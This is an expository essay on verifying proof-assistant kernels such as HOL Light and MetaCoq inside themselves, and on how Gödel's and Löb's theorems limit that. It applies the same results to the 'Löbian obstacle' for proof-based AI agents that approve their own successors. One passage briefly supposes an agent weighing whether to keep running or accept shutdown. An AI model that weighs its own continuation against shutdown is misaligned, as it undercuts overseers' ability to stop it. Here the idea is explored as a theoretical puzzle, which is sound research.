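# Self-verified proof assistant kernels and whether an agent can trust its own reasoning

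## What can a formal system say about its own proofs?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Its users are people and, increasingly, other programs. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long or intricate to referee by hand, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or processor design meets its specification. Coq (which its developers now call Rocq), Lean and HOL Light are well-known examples.

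People rely on proof assistants to catch mistakes, so mistakes in the assistants themselves are a concern. Several research groups have therefore verified a proof assistant's checking code inside that same proof assistant. Two theorems of mathematical logic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, restrict what such a verification can establish, though more narrowly than people often suppose. The theorems also matter to researchers who ask whether a reasoning machine could have grounds for trusting its own conclusions, or those of a program that will replace it.

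### Checking a proof

Most of the code in a proof assistant, such as search procedures, libraries and notation, exists for convenience. Only the kernel determines whether a proof is accepted, so an error elsewhere may make a proof attempt fail but cannot let a false theorem through. A kernel can be short; Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes one with about 400 lines of code and ten primitive rules of inference. Every theorem in HOL Light must be derived using those rules, three axioms and two principles for making definitions, however elaborate the procedure that found it.

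Coq and Lean rest on type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. Checking a proof then amounts to type-checking a program. Take the proposition

A → (A → B) → B

which reads "if A holds, then if A implies B, B holds". A proof of it is the term

λx:A. λf:A→B. f x

In the term λx. λf. f x, the symbol λ marks the input of a function. The term takes a proof x of A, then a function f that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and applies f to x. The kernel checks it from the inside out. Since x has type A and f has type A → B, the application rule gives f x the type B. The rule for λ then gives the inner function the type (A → B) → B and the whole term the type A → (A → B) → B. This matches the stated proposition, so the kernel accepts the term. If the term had x f in place of f x, the kernel would reject it, because A need not be a type of functions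 and so the application rule would not apply.

Coq's real kernel has many more rules than this, and implementing them efficiently is delicate. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that an average of one critical bug a year has been found in the kernel. For example, one piece of code lacked a substitution for some time, and a determined user could have exploited this to prove False, the proposition that should have no proof.

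### Coded proofs, Gödel and Löb

Logicians distinguish the object theory, about which one reasons, from the metatheory, in which one does the reasoning. Gödel found in 1931 that a single theory can play both parts. Let T be any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic. Its formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can assign a number to each. Checking a proof is a computation, and arithmetic can express computations. Hence there is a formula Prov(p, φ) of T which holds exactly when p is the number of a correct proof of φ, and from it one defines the provability predicate:

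Pr(φ) = "there is a p such that Prov(p, φ)"

(Inside these brackets φ stands for the number that codes the formula.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three properties of this predicate, which Löb isolated and on which everything below depends:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Pr(φ).
- (b) T proves Pr(φ → χ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(χ)).
- (c) T proves Pr(φ) → Pr(Pr(φ)).

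Property (a) holds because every proof has a number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof. Property (b) means that one can join two proofs and add a step of modus ponens. Property (c) is property (a) proved inside T, and it takes the most work to establish.

If ⊥ denotes a contradiction, then ¬Pr(⊥) expresses the consistency of T. Gödel's second theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬Pr(⊥). A consistent T can still prove, for each particular number p, that p does not code a proof of ⊥, but it cannot prove the generalization over all p.

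Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) proved the more general result that if T proves Pr(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. T proves that Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so it proves this implication for the sentence and therefore proves the sentence itself.

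T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only for those φ that T already proves. This surprises most people who encounter it, because the statement looks like a truism. It resembles the principle that whatever one knows is true, which many logics of knowledge take as an axiom.

The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, a general method for building self-referential sentences, to obtain a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (Pr(ψ) → φ). Informally, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose that T proves Pr(φ) → φ. Then each numbered formula in the following argument, which is slightly rearranged from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a theorem of T.

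1. ψ → (Pr(ψ) → φ), which is one half of the equivalence for ψ.
2. Pr(ψ) → Pr(Pr(ψ) → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. Pr(ψ) → (Pr(Pr(ψ)) → Pr(φ)), from line 2 by (b).
4. Pr(ψ) → Pr(Pr(ψ)), by (c).
5. Pr(ψ) → Pr(φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. Pr(ψ) → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. ψ, from line 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. Pr(ψ), from line 7 by (a).
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. The formula Pr(⊥) → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬Pr(⊥), so if T proves its own consistency, Löb's theorem yields a proof of ⊥ in T, and T is inconsistent.

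All of this depends on how one formalizes "provable". *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) discusses a variant due to Rosser, in which p counts as a proof of φ only if no number up to p codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, this variant picks out exactly the same theorems as Pr, but T can prove that ⊥ has no Rosser-style proof. Some number k codes a proof of ¬⊥, so any proof of ⊥ numbered k or above fails Rosser's test, and T can check the numbers below k one at a time. This does little to solve the problem, because the definition itself screens out contradictions and T cannot prove that the two notions of proof coincide. A kernel checks only the proof it receives, without searching for a shorter refutation, so Pr is the predicate that describes its behavior.

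### Three claims about a checker

Calling a proof assistant sound can mean any of three things. Implementation correctness means that whenever the checker accepts a term t as a proof of A, the rules of the theory allow a derivation of A by t. Consistency means that the rules allow no derivation of ⊥. Reflection means that if φ is derivable, then φ holds.

If T is consistent, Gödel's theorem shows that T cannot prove its own consistency. T therefore cannot prove every instance of reflection, because the instance with ⊥ for φ is the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the instance for a given φ only if it can prove φ itself. Reflection must also be a scheme, with a separate instance for each φ, because a single sentence stating that everything provable is true would need a truth predicate for all sentences of T, and Tarski proved that T cannot define one.

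Neither theorem applies to implementation correctness. A checker that rejects every input trivially satisfies the definition, and even a fairly weak theory can prove that it does. Proving a useful checker correct takes far more work, but the claim is still only about the relation between two pieces of syntax, the program and the rules. It doesn't imply that the rules are any good. If the rules permitted a derivation of ⊥, a checker could accept it and still be correct.

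The record of actual bugs suggests that implementation correctness is still valuable. Early versions of HOL, the family to which HOL Light belongs, did contain an error in the logic itself, which allowed certain faulty definitions of constants. But according to Harrison's paper on HOL Light, almost all the implementation bugs in these systems came from code that mishandled the renaming of variables, which is a fault in the program rather than in the logical rules. Sozeau and colleagues similarly describe Coq's theory as very stable, while bugs keep turning up in its kernel.

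Verifying a checker with itself raises a worry about circularity, because a bug in the checker might let through a bogus proof that the checker has no bugs. Harrison replies that it would be odd for a bug that nobody has noticed in any other use to appear in exactly this proof, and that HOL Light can export its proofs for rechecking in Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic with quite different code. The second reply seems better because it does not depend on anyone's sense of what would be odd. No comparable remedy exists for a proof of consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, even if Gödel had not shown that consistent theories cannot produce such a proof.

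### Normalization

In type theory the consistency question usually appears in another form. Terms are programs, and programs run. A step of running replaces a function applied to an argument by the body of the function with the argument put in. If a is a proof of A and g a proof of A → B, the proof term from above applied to a and g runs like this:

(λx:A. λf:A→B. f x) a g

reduces to (λf:A→B. f a) g

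which reduces to g a

If a and g are variables, g a cannot be reduced further, so it is the normal form. Read as a proof, the first line takes a detour through a general lemma, while the last goes straight to the conclusion. The kernel also needs reduction to check proofs. A proof that a property holds of 2 + 2 should also serve as a proof that it holds of 4, and the kernel establishes that the two propositions match by computing the sum.

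A type theory is normalizing if every well-typed term reaches a normal form in this way, and strongly normalizing if this happens regardless of the order of the steps. If a type theory allowed a definition such as "let p, of type False, be p", running p would never end, and p would be a proof of False. Coq has a guard condition on recursive definitions that excludes such definitions.

Normalization implies consistency. In Coq, False is a type defined with no constructors, which are the basic ways of making an element. Suppose that t were a closed proof of False, meaning one with no free variables and no added axioms. By normalization t has a normal form, and since reduction preserves types, the normal form is also a closed proof of False. It is not a variable, because it is closed, and it is not a λ-term, because those have function types. It is also not an application of a function that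 can still run. If the function were a λ-term, the application would reduce. If it were a case analysis or a recursive function, its argument would be a closed normal element of a type defined by constructors, so the argument would begin with a constructor and the computation could continue. The only remaining possibility is a constructor of False, and there are none, so t cannot exist.

This argument is elementary reasoning about finite terms, and a theory like Coq's can carry it out about itself. If Coq's theory proved that all its terms normalize, it would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So a consistent type theory of this strength cannot prove its own normalization. As with consistency, the obstacle is to proving the general statement, since any single term can be checked by running it. Sozeau and colleagues therefore assume strong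 normalization in their verification of Coq's checker. They also note that Gödel worked in classical arithmetic. His argument also goes through in constructive arithmetic, but they know of no precise published statement for Coq's theory, although few people would expect the result to fail there.

### Reflection as an axiom and as a rule

If T cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ", one may still add it as an axiom for every φ. The result depends on which notion of provability the new axioms mention. If they mention provability in the old T, they produce a stronger theory that still cannot prove the corresponding statements about its own provability, and the process can repeat. Turing studied such sequences in 1939, and Feferman later coined the name "reflection principle" for axioms that express trust in the axioms one already has. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and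 Kumar build a reflection principle for higher-order logic in a proof assistant, and they get the added strength by assuming that a very large infinite set exists. If the new axioms instead mention provability in the new theory, which includes those axioms, Löb's theorem applies to every φ and the theory proves everything.

A reflection rule allows φ to be inferred once T has proved Pr(φ). Unlike the reflection axiom, it does not provide the implication Pr(φ) → φ. This difference blocks Löb's proof at line 5, where T has proved Pr(ψ) → Pr(φ). With the axiom, line 6, Pr(ψ) → φ, follows. The rule does not apply because it requires Pr(φ) itself to be a theorem, and line 5 gives Pr(φ) only under the hypothesis Pr(ψ).

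The rule is usually harmless because it adds no theorems to a 1-consistent theory. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist. If a 1-consistent T proves Pr(φ), then a proof of φ exists, so φ was already a theorem. The rule is therefore conservative, and its only effect is to shorten proofs. Consistency alone is not enough. If we add to a consistent theory S the false axiom that S is inconsistent, the result is still consistent by Gödel's theorem, but it proves Pr(⊥), and the rule would turn that into a proof of ⊥.

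Proof assistants can use the rule in practice. Suppose that a fast program D decides formulas of a certain kind, and that T proves once that D(φ) implies Pr(φ) for every such formula φ. From then on, a run of D can replace a long derivation. Harrison doubted in his survey that provers needed this. He had implemented a deliberately awkward algorithm using HOL's primitive rules and found it only about forty times slower than a direct implementation. That figure may not apply to today's computers and proofs, and it concerns speed, so it doesn't affect the logic of the rule.

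However, T cannot prove that the rule is conservative, because it cannot prove its own 1-consistency. If proofs in T may use the rule, we need a second provability predicate, Pr₁, that covers proofs containing such steps, and T proves Pr₁(Pr(φ)) → Pr₁(φ). A rule that covers Pr₁ then requires Pr₂, and so on. No single predicate with properties (a) to (c) can replace this hierarchy. For such a predicate, T would prove Pr(Pr(φ)) → Pr(φ), which is the axiom again with Pr(φ) in place of φ. Löb's theorem would then give Pr(φ), and the rule would give φ, for any φ.

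The rule is often enough for a proof checker, because it handles proofs that already exist. An agent that has to approve a successor before the successor has proved anything has no theorem Pr(φ) to which it could apply the rule. It needs the implication for every φ on which the successor might act, and this is the source of what AI safety researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

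## Why can a proof-based agent not approve a successor that reasons as it does?

In 2012 and 2013, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, tried to describe an AI system that could rewrite itself many times and keep its original goal. Benja Fallenstein told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, that the project started from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same. People would then choose only the first machine's goal, and each later machine would have whatever goal its predecessor gave it.

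In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) state the problem in formal logic. They call an agent "tiling" if the way it makes decisions leads it to approve building agents very similar to itself, with the same goal. An agent that acts on proofs has difficulty approving even an exact copy of itself, though one would expect that to be the easiest successor to approve.

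### The model

The agent reasons in a theory T, which includes arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. For each action b, define

Good(b) = "b either achieves the goal or has no effect that matters"

The agent takes an action b only if it has found a proof of Good(b) in T. Otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose the agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the town below from flooding. Before it opens a gate, it must prove from its description of the river that the water will stay within the banks. Building a successor is also an action, so before the agent writes a new program, installs it on a faster computer and connects that computer to the gates, it must prove that doing so is good.

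Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't expect a real AI system to work like this. They use first-order logic, the standard language for theories such as T, because logicians know how to make it refer to its own proofs. They call it a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. Proofs interest them because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of at least one corruption in a billion rewrites is about 63 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some chance of corruption every time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is no riskier than the first.

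One participant in the online discussion of the paper objected that the risk might shrink with each rewrite. If the risks are 1 percent, 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on, their total stays below 2 percent no matter how many rewrites there are. The arithmetic is right, but one would need a reason to expect each rewrite to be ten times safer than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare their model to a recipe for perfect chess that assumes unlimited computing power. The recipe would not be enough to build a working chess computer, but anyone who could not write it would be too confused about chess to build one. They say they cannot be certain that the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

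### Deriving the obstacle

Let the parent be an agent of this kind, and let the successor have the same goal and the same rule, so that it also acts only on proofs in T. The parent can read the successor's code. It needs to prove that whatever the successor does will be good, and the natural argument, for an arbitrary action b, is this:

1. If the successor takes b, it has found a proof of Good(b) in T.
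2. So if the successor takes b, then Pr(Good(b)).
3. Pr(Good(b)) → Good(b).
4. So if the successor takes b, then Good(b).

The first line follows from the successor's code, and the second restates it using the provability predicate. The third is a reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given b only if T already proves Good(b). The parent does not know which actions will come up, so it needs the principle for every b. T would then have to prove that every action is good, including opening all the gates during a storm. A parent with such a theory could approve its successor, but it could also approve anything else, so its rule would no longer protect the town.

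People who look at the two programs from outside would find the four lines convincing, because they take T's theorems to be true. The parent has no proof of that premise, so it cannot approve the successor even if it understands the successor's code completely.

If the parent knows only that the successor acts on proofs in T, it cannot avoid line 3 by showing that the successor will never take a bad action. Let b be the action of opening all the gates. The successor takes b only if T proves Good(b), so the parent would only need to prove ¬Pr(Good(b)). But a contradiction implies every statement, so T proves Pr(⊥) → Pr(Good(b)). If T also proved ¬Pr(Good(b)), it would prove ¬Pr(⊥), its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent T. So T cannot rule out a proof that an action is good, even when the action is disastrous. The parent could still exclude b if it knew something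 else about the successor, such as that it never considers b. It could also limit the successor to proofs below some length and check them all beforehand, but then it would have done the successor's entire search itself.

Relaxing the rule does not help either. Suppose that an action counts as acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable:

Acc(b) ↔ (Good(b) ∨ Pr(Acc(b)))

Now Pr(Acc(b)) → Acc(b), which looks like the missing step, holds by definition. By Löb's theorem, Acc(b) is then provable for every b, whether or not b floods the town. Like Henkin's sentence, Acc(b) is provable merely because its provability would make it true.

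### Why not check each proof as it comes?

A parent that stays in charge can check each finished proof of Good(b), so it never needs line 3. But then the new program only makes suggestions. A successor makes the decisions itself, perhaps on a faster machine or after the parent has stopped running, so the parent has to approve it beforehand.

The parent also cannot list the successor's future actions and check them. To know what a better planner will do in each situation, the parent would have to plan equally well, and then it would have little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require any solution to work without such predictions, and call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In their formalism, the parent may refer to the successor's actions only through general statements that begin "for every action b". A programmer can have good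 reason to expect a chess program to win without predicting its moves, and the parent should be able to reason about its successor in the same way.

The longer the chain of successors, the more general the agent's reasoning must be. An agent that approves its immediate successor is indirectly responsible for the millionth, whose design may rest on principles nobody has discovered yet. Since the first agent cannot examine that design, it can only argue that the millionth agent will be safe because a safe agent approved it. It must then use the same argument, including line 3, for each earlier approval back to the start of the chain.

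### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not rule out reflection axioms about a weaker theory, so the parent can approve a successor that acts on proofs in a theory weaker than the parent's.

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, together with the description of the dam and the river, and suppose that no weaker theory is adequate for the work. Let T₁ be T₀ with the additional axioms

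"for every x, if T₀ proves φ(x), then φ(x)"

one for each formula φ. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and continue up to T₅. A parent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because line 3 now reads "if T₄ proves Good(b), then Good(b)", and T₅ has this as an axiom for all b at once. The successor can approve only an agent with T₃ or less, and so on down.

| Generation | Theory | Strongest theory it can approve | What it can no longer prove |
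|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₅ | T₄ | |
| 2 | T₄ | T₃ | T₄ is consistent |
| 3 | T₃ | T₂ | T₃ is consistent |
| 4 | T₂ | T₁ | T₂ is consistent |
| 5 | T₁ | T₀ | T₁ is consistent |
| 6 | T₀ | none that is adequate | T₀ is consistent |

After five handovers the chain ends with an agent that can run the dam but can never approve a replacement.

With the losses in the last column, agents also lose theorems about ordinary programs. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, and after each cut the monster grows extra copies of part of what remains. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove the result for all heights together. T₁ can, so the fifth agent, unlike the sixth, could guarantee that a program that plays the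 game against any hydra it is given will eventually stop.

An agent that starts with a higher-numbered theory can make more handovers before it has to stop. For example, T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand. Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on gives a single theory, T_ω, which proves the soundness of each of them. But the first successor of an agent with T_ω has to use some particular theory from the list, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows only finitely many further handovers. Logicians continue the numbering beyond ω with larger infinite ordinals, but the number of handovers is still finite because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

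A comment on the post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* proposed that each agent in a chain accept its predecessor's results by axiom. If the first agent proves theorems in T₀, the second can rely on all of them by using T₁, which adds that axiom, and the theories get stronger along the chain. But the first agent has to approve the second, and T₀ gives it no grounds for relying on T₁.

The chain from T₅ to T₀ also does not solve the problem that prompted the research. According to *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky asked in a talk how an AI could replace itself with a better one that believes as much mathematics as the original.

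### An infinite descending sequence

An infinite list of theories that all contain T, each proving the next one sound, would allow unlimited handovers. Let the theories be U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, where each Uₙ consists of T and the axioms "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. No theory on the list has an axiom about its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not appear to rule the list out.

U₀ is inconsistent because it proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do. The theories all follow one pattern, so raising every index in a U₀ proof by one gives a U₁ proof. U₀ can verify that this always works, and therefore proves that any contradiction provable in U₀ is also provable in U₁. It also has the axiom that if U₁ proves a contradiction, then a contradiction is true. Since U₀ proves that no contradiction is true, it proves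 that U₁ is consistent, and therefore that U₀ is too.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the construction by putting a condition in front of each axiom. In one version T is Peano arithmetic, and the condition concerns ZF, the much stronger Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory on which most of mathematics rests. The axioms of Uₙ become

ψ(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

where ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then T can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, each by a calculation. Every Uₙ can therefore satisfy its own condition and prove the soundness of Uₙ₊₁ in full. What T cannot prove is that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that is the consistency of ZF. Raising the indices in a proof now means replacing the calculation for one number by a calculation for the next, and U₀ has no general proof that these calculations will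 always succeed. The argument that destroyed the simpler version stops there.

The proof that U₀ is consistent uses a slightly stronger theory, T⁺, which adds to T a predicate for truth in T's language. Suppose U₀ proved a contradiction. Valid steps lead from true axioms only to true conclusions, so the proof must use a false axiom. The axioms of T are true, so the false axiom must have the form displayed above with n = 0. For it to be false, ψ(0) must hold and U₁ must prove some false φ. But then U₁ also has a false axiom, so ψ(1) holds and U₂ proves something false, and so on. So ψ(n) holds for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. T⁺ therefore proves that if U₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, T⁺ could verify the contradiction by calculation and would then prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can carry out any argument that T⁺ can, so it would then prove its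 own consistency, which is impossible.

The construction meets the stated requirement: every agent in an endless sequence can approve the next, and none has a theory weaker than T. However, U₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent, because adding the assumption that ZF is consistent makes the index-raising argument work again and produces a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this theorem is false, and U₀ is consistent but not 1-consistent.

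How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. If U₀ proves that something checkable will never happen, then it never will, because U₀ could prove any counterexample by calculation and would then contradict itself. The false theorem therefore can't mislead an agent whose goal is to keep the town from ever flooding, at least if the agent has an exact and computable model of the river. An agent that wants something to happen eventually doesn't have this protection. U₀ proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually find one and stop. An agent with the goal of starting a program that eventually stops could choose this one, with a valid proof in U₀ that it had succeeded, and the program would run forever.

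The infinite sequence shows that Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless chain of proof-based agents whose theories all contain T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not offer the sequence as a way to build anything. They write in their abstract that their technical methods only partially address the underlying puzzles, and that they have not found a decision criterion for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities. Parametric polymorphism, a second construction in the paper, avoids the false theorem but has a different drawback.

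### Keeping the checker fixed

Some early readers thought none of this was necessary, because an engineer could divide the agent into a planner, which proposes actions and changes to the agent's code, and a checker, which blocks every proposal that lacks a proof in T. Everything except the checker could change. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper argued that a similar division would protect an AI system from its own mistakes, but conceded that the restrictions might also stop it from becoming very capable.

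A design like this seems enough for many improvements. Suppose the planner contains a slow sorting routine and proposes a faster one. T can prove that both routines always return the same list, so the new program will choose the same actions as the old one, only sooner. If the rule for changes is that the new version must do no worse than the old one, this proof satisfies it without a proof that T is sound. Compiler writers routinely rely on this kind of reasoning.

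A planner that finds better plans will take different actions, which makes the comparison harder. The designers can argue that every action must still pass the checker, that the checker passes only what T proves good, and that what T proves is true. The agent can accept every step but the last, which is line 3 again. If replacing the planner counts as an action under the agent's rule, the agent cannot approve it, even though the checker is unchanged.

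The designers can avoid this problem by exempting such changes from the rule, so that the agent may alter anything except the checker without first proving the alteration good. If T is sound, the checker has no bugs, and no change can bypass it, then the system will take only good actions. I see no logical flaw in this, and it may be the sensible choice for a single program on a single machine. But the agent can never adopt a better theory or a faster checker, and its permission to change comes from the designers' confidence in T, not from anything the agent has proved.

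The exemption also applies only to changes that the designers anticipated. Suppose the agent meets a machine built by someone else, with different code, that also acts only on proofs in T. The agent has as much reason to rely on that machine as on its own next version, but the exemption does not cover the machine. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle, an agent should treat itself as part of the world and judge its future versions by the standards it applies to any other physical system. Yudkowsky raised this objection to a solution by Wei Dai, in which the agent's rule refers to the agent's own source code and treats self-modification separately from other actions.

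Dai pointed out that the obstacle appears even when an agent changes nothing. A proof-based agent might have to decide whether to keep running when it will later have the opportunity to blow up the Earth. Its future self would do this only after finding a proof in T that it was the best thing to do. Since the agent cannot prove that no such proof exists, it cannot prove that continuing is better than shutting down. Another participant in the discussion imagined offering the agent ten dollars to destroy itself. The agent can prove that it will get the money but not that its survival is worth anything. A fixed checker does not help, because the agent's difficulty is predicting its own decisions.

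A later post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, gives the agent its designers' confidence in the logic. Any agent that acts on proofs in a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its theorems are true, and the post argues that this belief covers proofs from every source, including other agents. This fairly describes how people use formal systems, and it justifies the agent in acting on any proof it encounters. But to approve a successor, the agent must use the belief as a premise when it works out what the successor will do. Its decisions then rest on the logic plus the belief, a stronger system than the logic alone. If the successor's decisions rest on the same system, the agent needs a reason to think that system is sound, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too if it can be written as a theory with a computable list of axioms.

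## What does MetaCoq prove about Coq's checker, and what does it assume?

One way to act on trust in a logic is to write the trust down as an axiom and reason from there. MetaCoq, a project to verify Coq's type checker inside Coq, does this. Its researchers formalized Coq's rules in Coq, wrote a checker in Coq's own programming language, and proved that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. By Gödel's theorem they could not also prove that all of Coq's terms normalize, so they assumed it. (When Coq became Rocq, the project became MetaRocq.)

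The idea is older than MetaCoq. In the late 1990s Barras and Werner, in *Coq in Coq*, verified a checker for the Calculus of Constructions, a fragment of Coq without inductive types such as the natural numbers. At first they assumed normalization as an axiom. They mainly wanted to find out whether this kind of software could be verified, and they knew that a normalization proof for the whole of Coq was out of reach. After finishing the checker, they proved normalization for the fragment, which Gödel's theorem allows because the fragment is weaker than Coq. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), Barras came closer to the full system in his 1999 thesis by adding inductive types and a hierarchy of universes, but he again had to assume normalization to show that type checking is decidable.

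### The rules and the checker

Coq's kernel has about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 lines of C for fast computation (Sozeau, 2021, *Touring the MetaCoq Project*). Before the MetaCoq team could verify a checker, they had to establish which theory this code implements. Published accounts described idealized versions of the theory, and the team had to work out some of the rules from the OCaml code.

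They call the resulting theory PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions. Its terms form an ordinary data type in Coq. For instance, the function λx:nat. x becomes

tLambda x nat (tRel 0)

where tRel 0 stands for the variable that the nearest λ introduces. PCUIC differs slightly from the kernel's own format. The kernel applies a function to a whole list of arguments at once and PCUIC applies it to one at a time, which makes proofs easier. The team proved that the two formats allow the same typings.

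The rules define a relation, written

Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T

which means that t has type T, given a list Σ of global definitions and axioms and a list Γ of local variables. The rule for applying a function is:

if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : Πx:A. B and Σ; Γ ⊢ u : A, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t u : B[u/x]

The type Πx:A. B is like A → B, except that B may mention the argument x, and B[u/x] is B with u in place of x. Another rule allows a term to change its type:

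if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : A and A ≤ B, and B is itself a well-formed type, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t : B

Here A ≤ B means A and B reduce to matching terms, except that B may use larger universes. If A ≤ B and B ≤ A, the two types are convertible, and Coq treats them as the same.

Universes show why it helps to state the rules separately from the program. A type of all types would lead to a contradiction, so Coq has a sequence Type₀, Type₁, Type₂, ..., each an element of the next. Users usually leave the levels open, and Coq collects constraints on them, such as u < v. Under the rules, a set of constraints is acceptable if some assignment of whole numbers to the levels satisfies all of them. A program can't try every assignment, so the checker builds a graph with an arrow of weight 1 for each "<" and weight 0 for each "≤", and tests whether every loop has weight 0. The constraints u < v, v ≤ w and w ≤ u fail both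 tests, since no numbers satisfy them and the loop through u, v and w has weight 1. Sozeau and colleagues proved that the two tests agree. Someone who switches to a faster graph algorithm only has to redo that proof.

The central function of the checker, infer, takes Σ, Γ and a term, and returns either a type or an error. Given an application t u, it infers a type for t and reduces it until it has the form Πx:A. B. Then it infers a type A′ for u, tests whether A′ ≤ A, and if so returns B[u/x]. Two theorems connect the function to the rules. For all well-formed Σ and Γ,

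- Soundness: if infer(Σ, Γ, t) = A, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t : A.
- Completeness: if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : B for some B, then infer(Σ, Γ, t) = A for some A with A ≤ B.

Soundness is implementation correctness, meaning that every type the checker reports is one the rules allow. Completeness means that whenever the rules allow a term any type, the checker finds the smallest one, which rules out a checker that rejects every input. Together, the theorems also mean that the checker can decide whether a proof t establishes a proposition B by inferring a type A for t and testing whether A ≤ B.

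Soundness is built into the type of the checker's infer function, which is written in Coq and returns A paired with a proof that Σ; Γ ⊢ t : A. A version that returned a wrong type would not compile. Completeness was not yet proved in 2020, when the function returned only a message on failure and left open whether the term had a type. Sozeau describes a later version in which comparing two types returns a proof that they match or a proof that they do not. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) presents the checker with proofs of both soundness and completeness. The work also revealed that Coq's official checker rejected some valid terms, an error corrected in Coq 8.14.

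Both theorems apply only to the new checker, not to the 30,000-line kernel that Coq's users run every day. In a small comparison from 2020, the new checker took 0.015 seconds and Coq's kernel took 0.002 seconds.

It also covers less of the language. The 2024 paper leaves out modules, which package definitions together; template polymorphism, an older mechanism for using one data type at several universe levels; and η-conversion, by which f and λx. f x count as the same function. Coq's standard library depends heavily on template polymorphism, so the checker could not check MetaCoq's own proofs in 2020 or process most of the library in 2021. The formalization also left out the kernel's fast conversion procedures and SProp, a universe of propositions in which any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. According to the project's own description, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Metarocq*,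 the formal rules now cover all of Rocq except η-conversion and template polymorphism.

### How the checker uses the assumption

Coq accepts a recursive function only if every chain of recursive calls ends. Functions usually guarantee this by making each call on a smaller piece of the input. That does not work for a function that reduces terms, because a reduction step can make a term larger. For example, the step from (λn. n + n) e to e + e copies the expression e.

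MetaCoq instead uses a predicate called accessibility, which Barras and Werner had also used. Write t ⇝ u if t reduces to u in one step. Then

Acc(t) holds if Acc(u) holds for every u with t ⇝ u

A normal form is accessible because it cannot be reduced. Any other term becomes accessible once every term it can reduce to in one step is accessible. A term that can reduce forever never becomes accessible.

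In Coq, a proof of Acc(t) is a piece of data that contains a proof of Acc(u) for each u to which t reduces. A function that receives t along with a proof of Acc(t) can therefore call itself on u with the proof of Acc(u), and to Coq this is ordinary recursion on a smaller piece of the input. The function only needs a first proof to start from, and the axiom of strong normalization provides it:

if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T for some T, then Acc(t)

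Comparing two types also involves moving around inside a term without reducing it. MetaCoq therefore measures progress with a pair, the whole term and the current position in it. A recursive call is allowed if the whole term has taken a reduction step, or if the term is unchanged and the position has moved forward in a fixed order. A finite term has finitely many positions, so the position cannot move forward forever.

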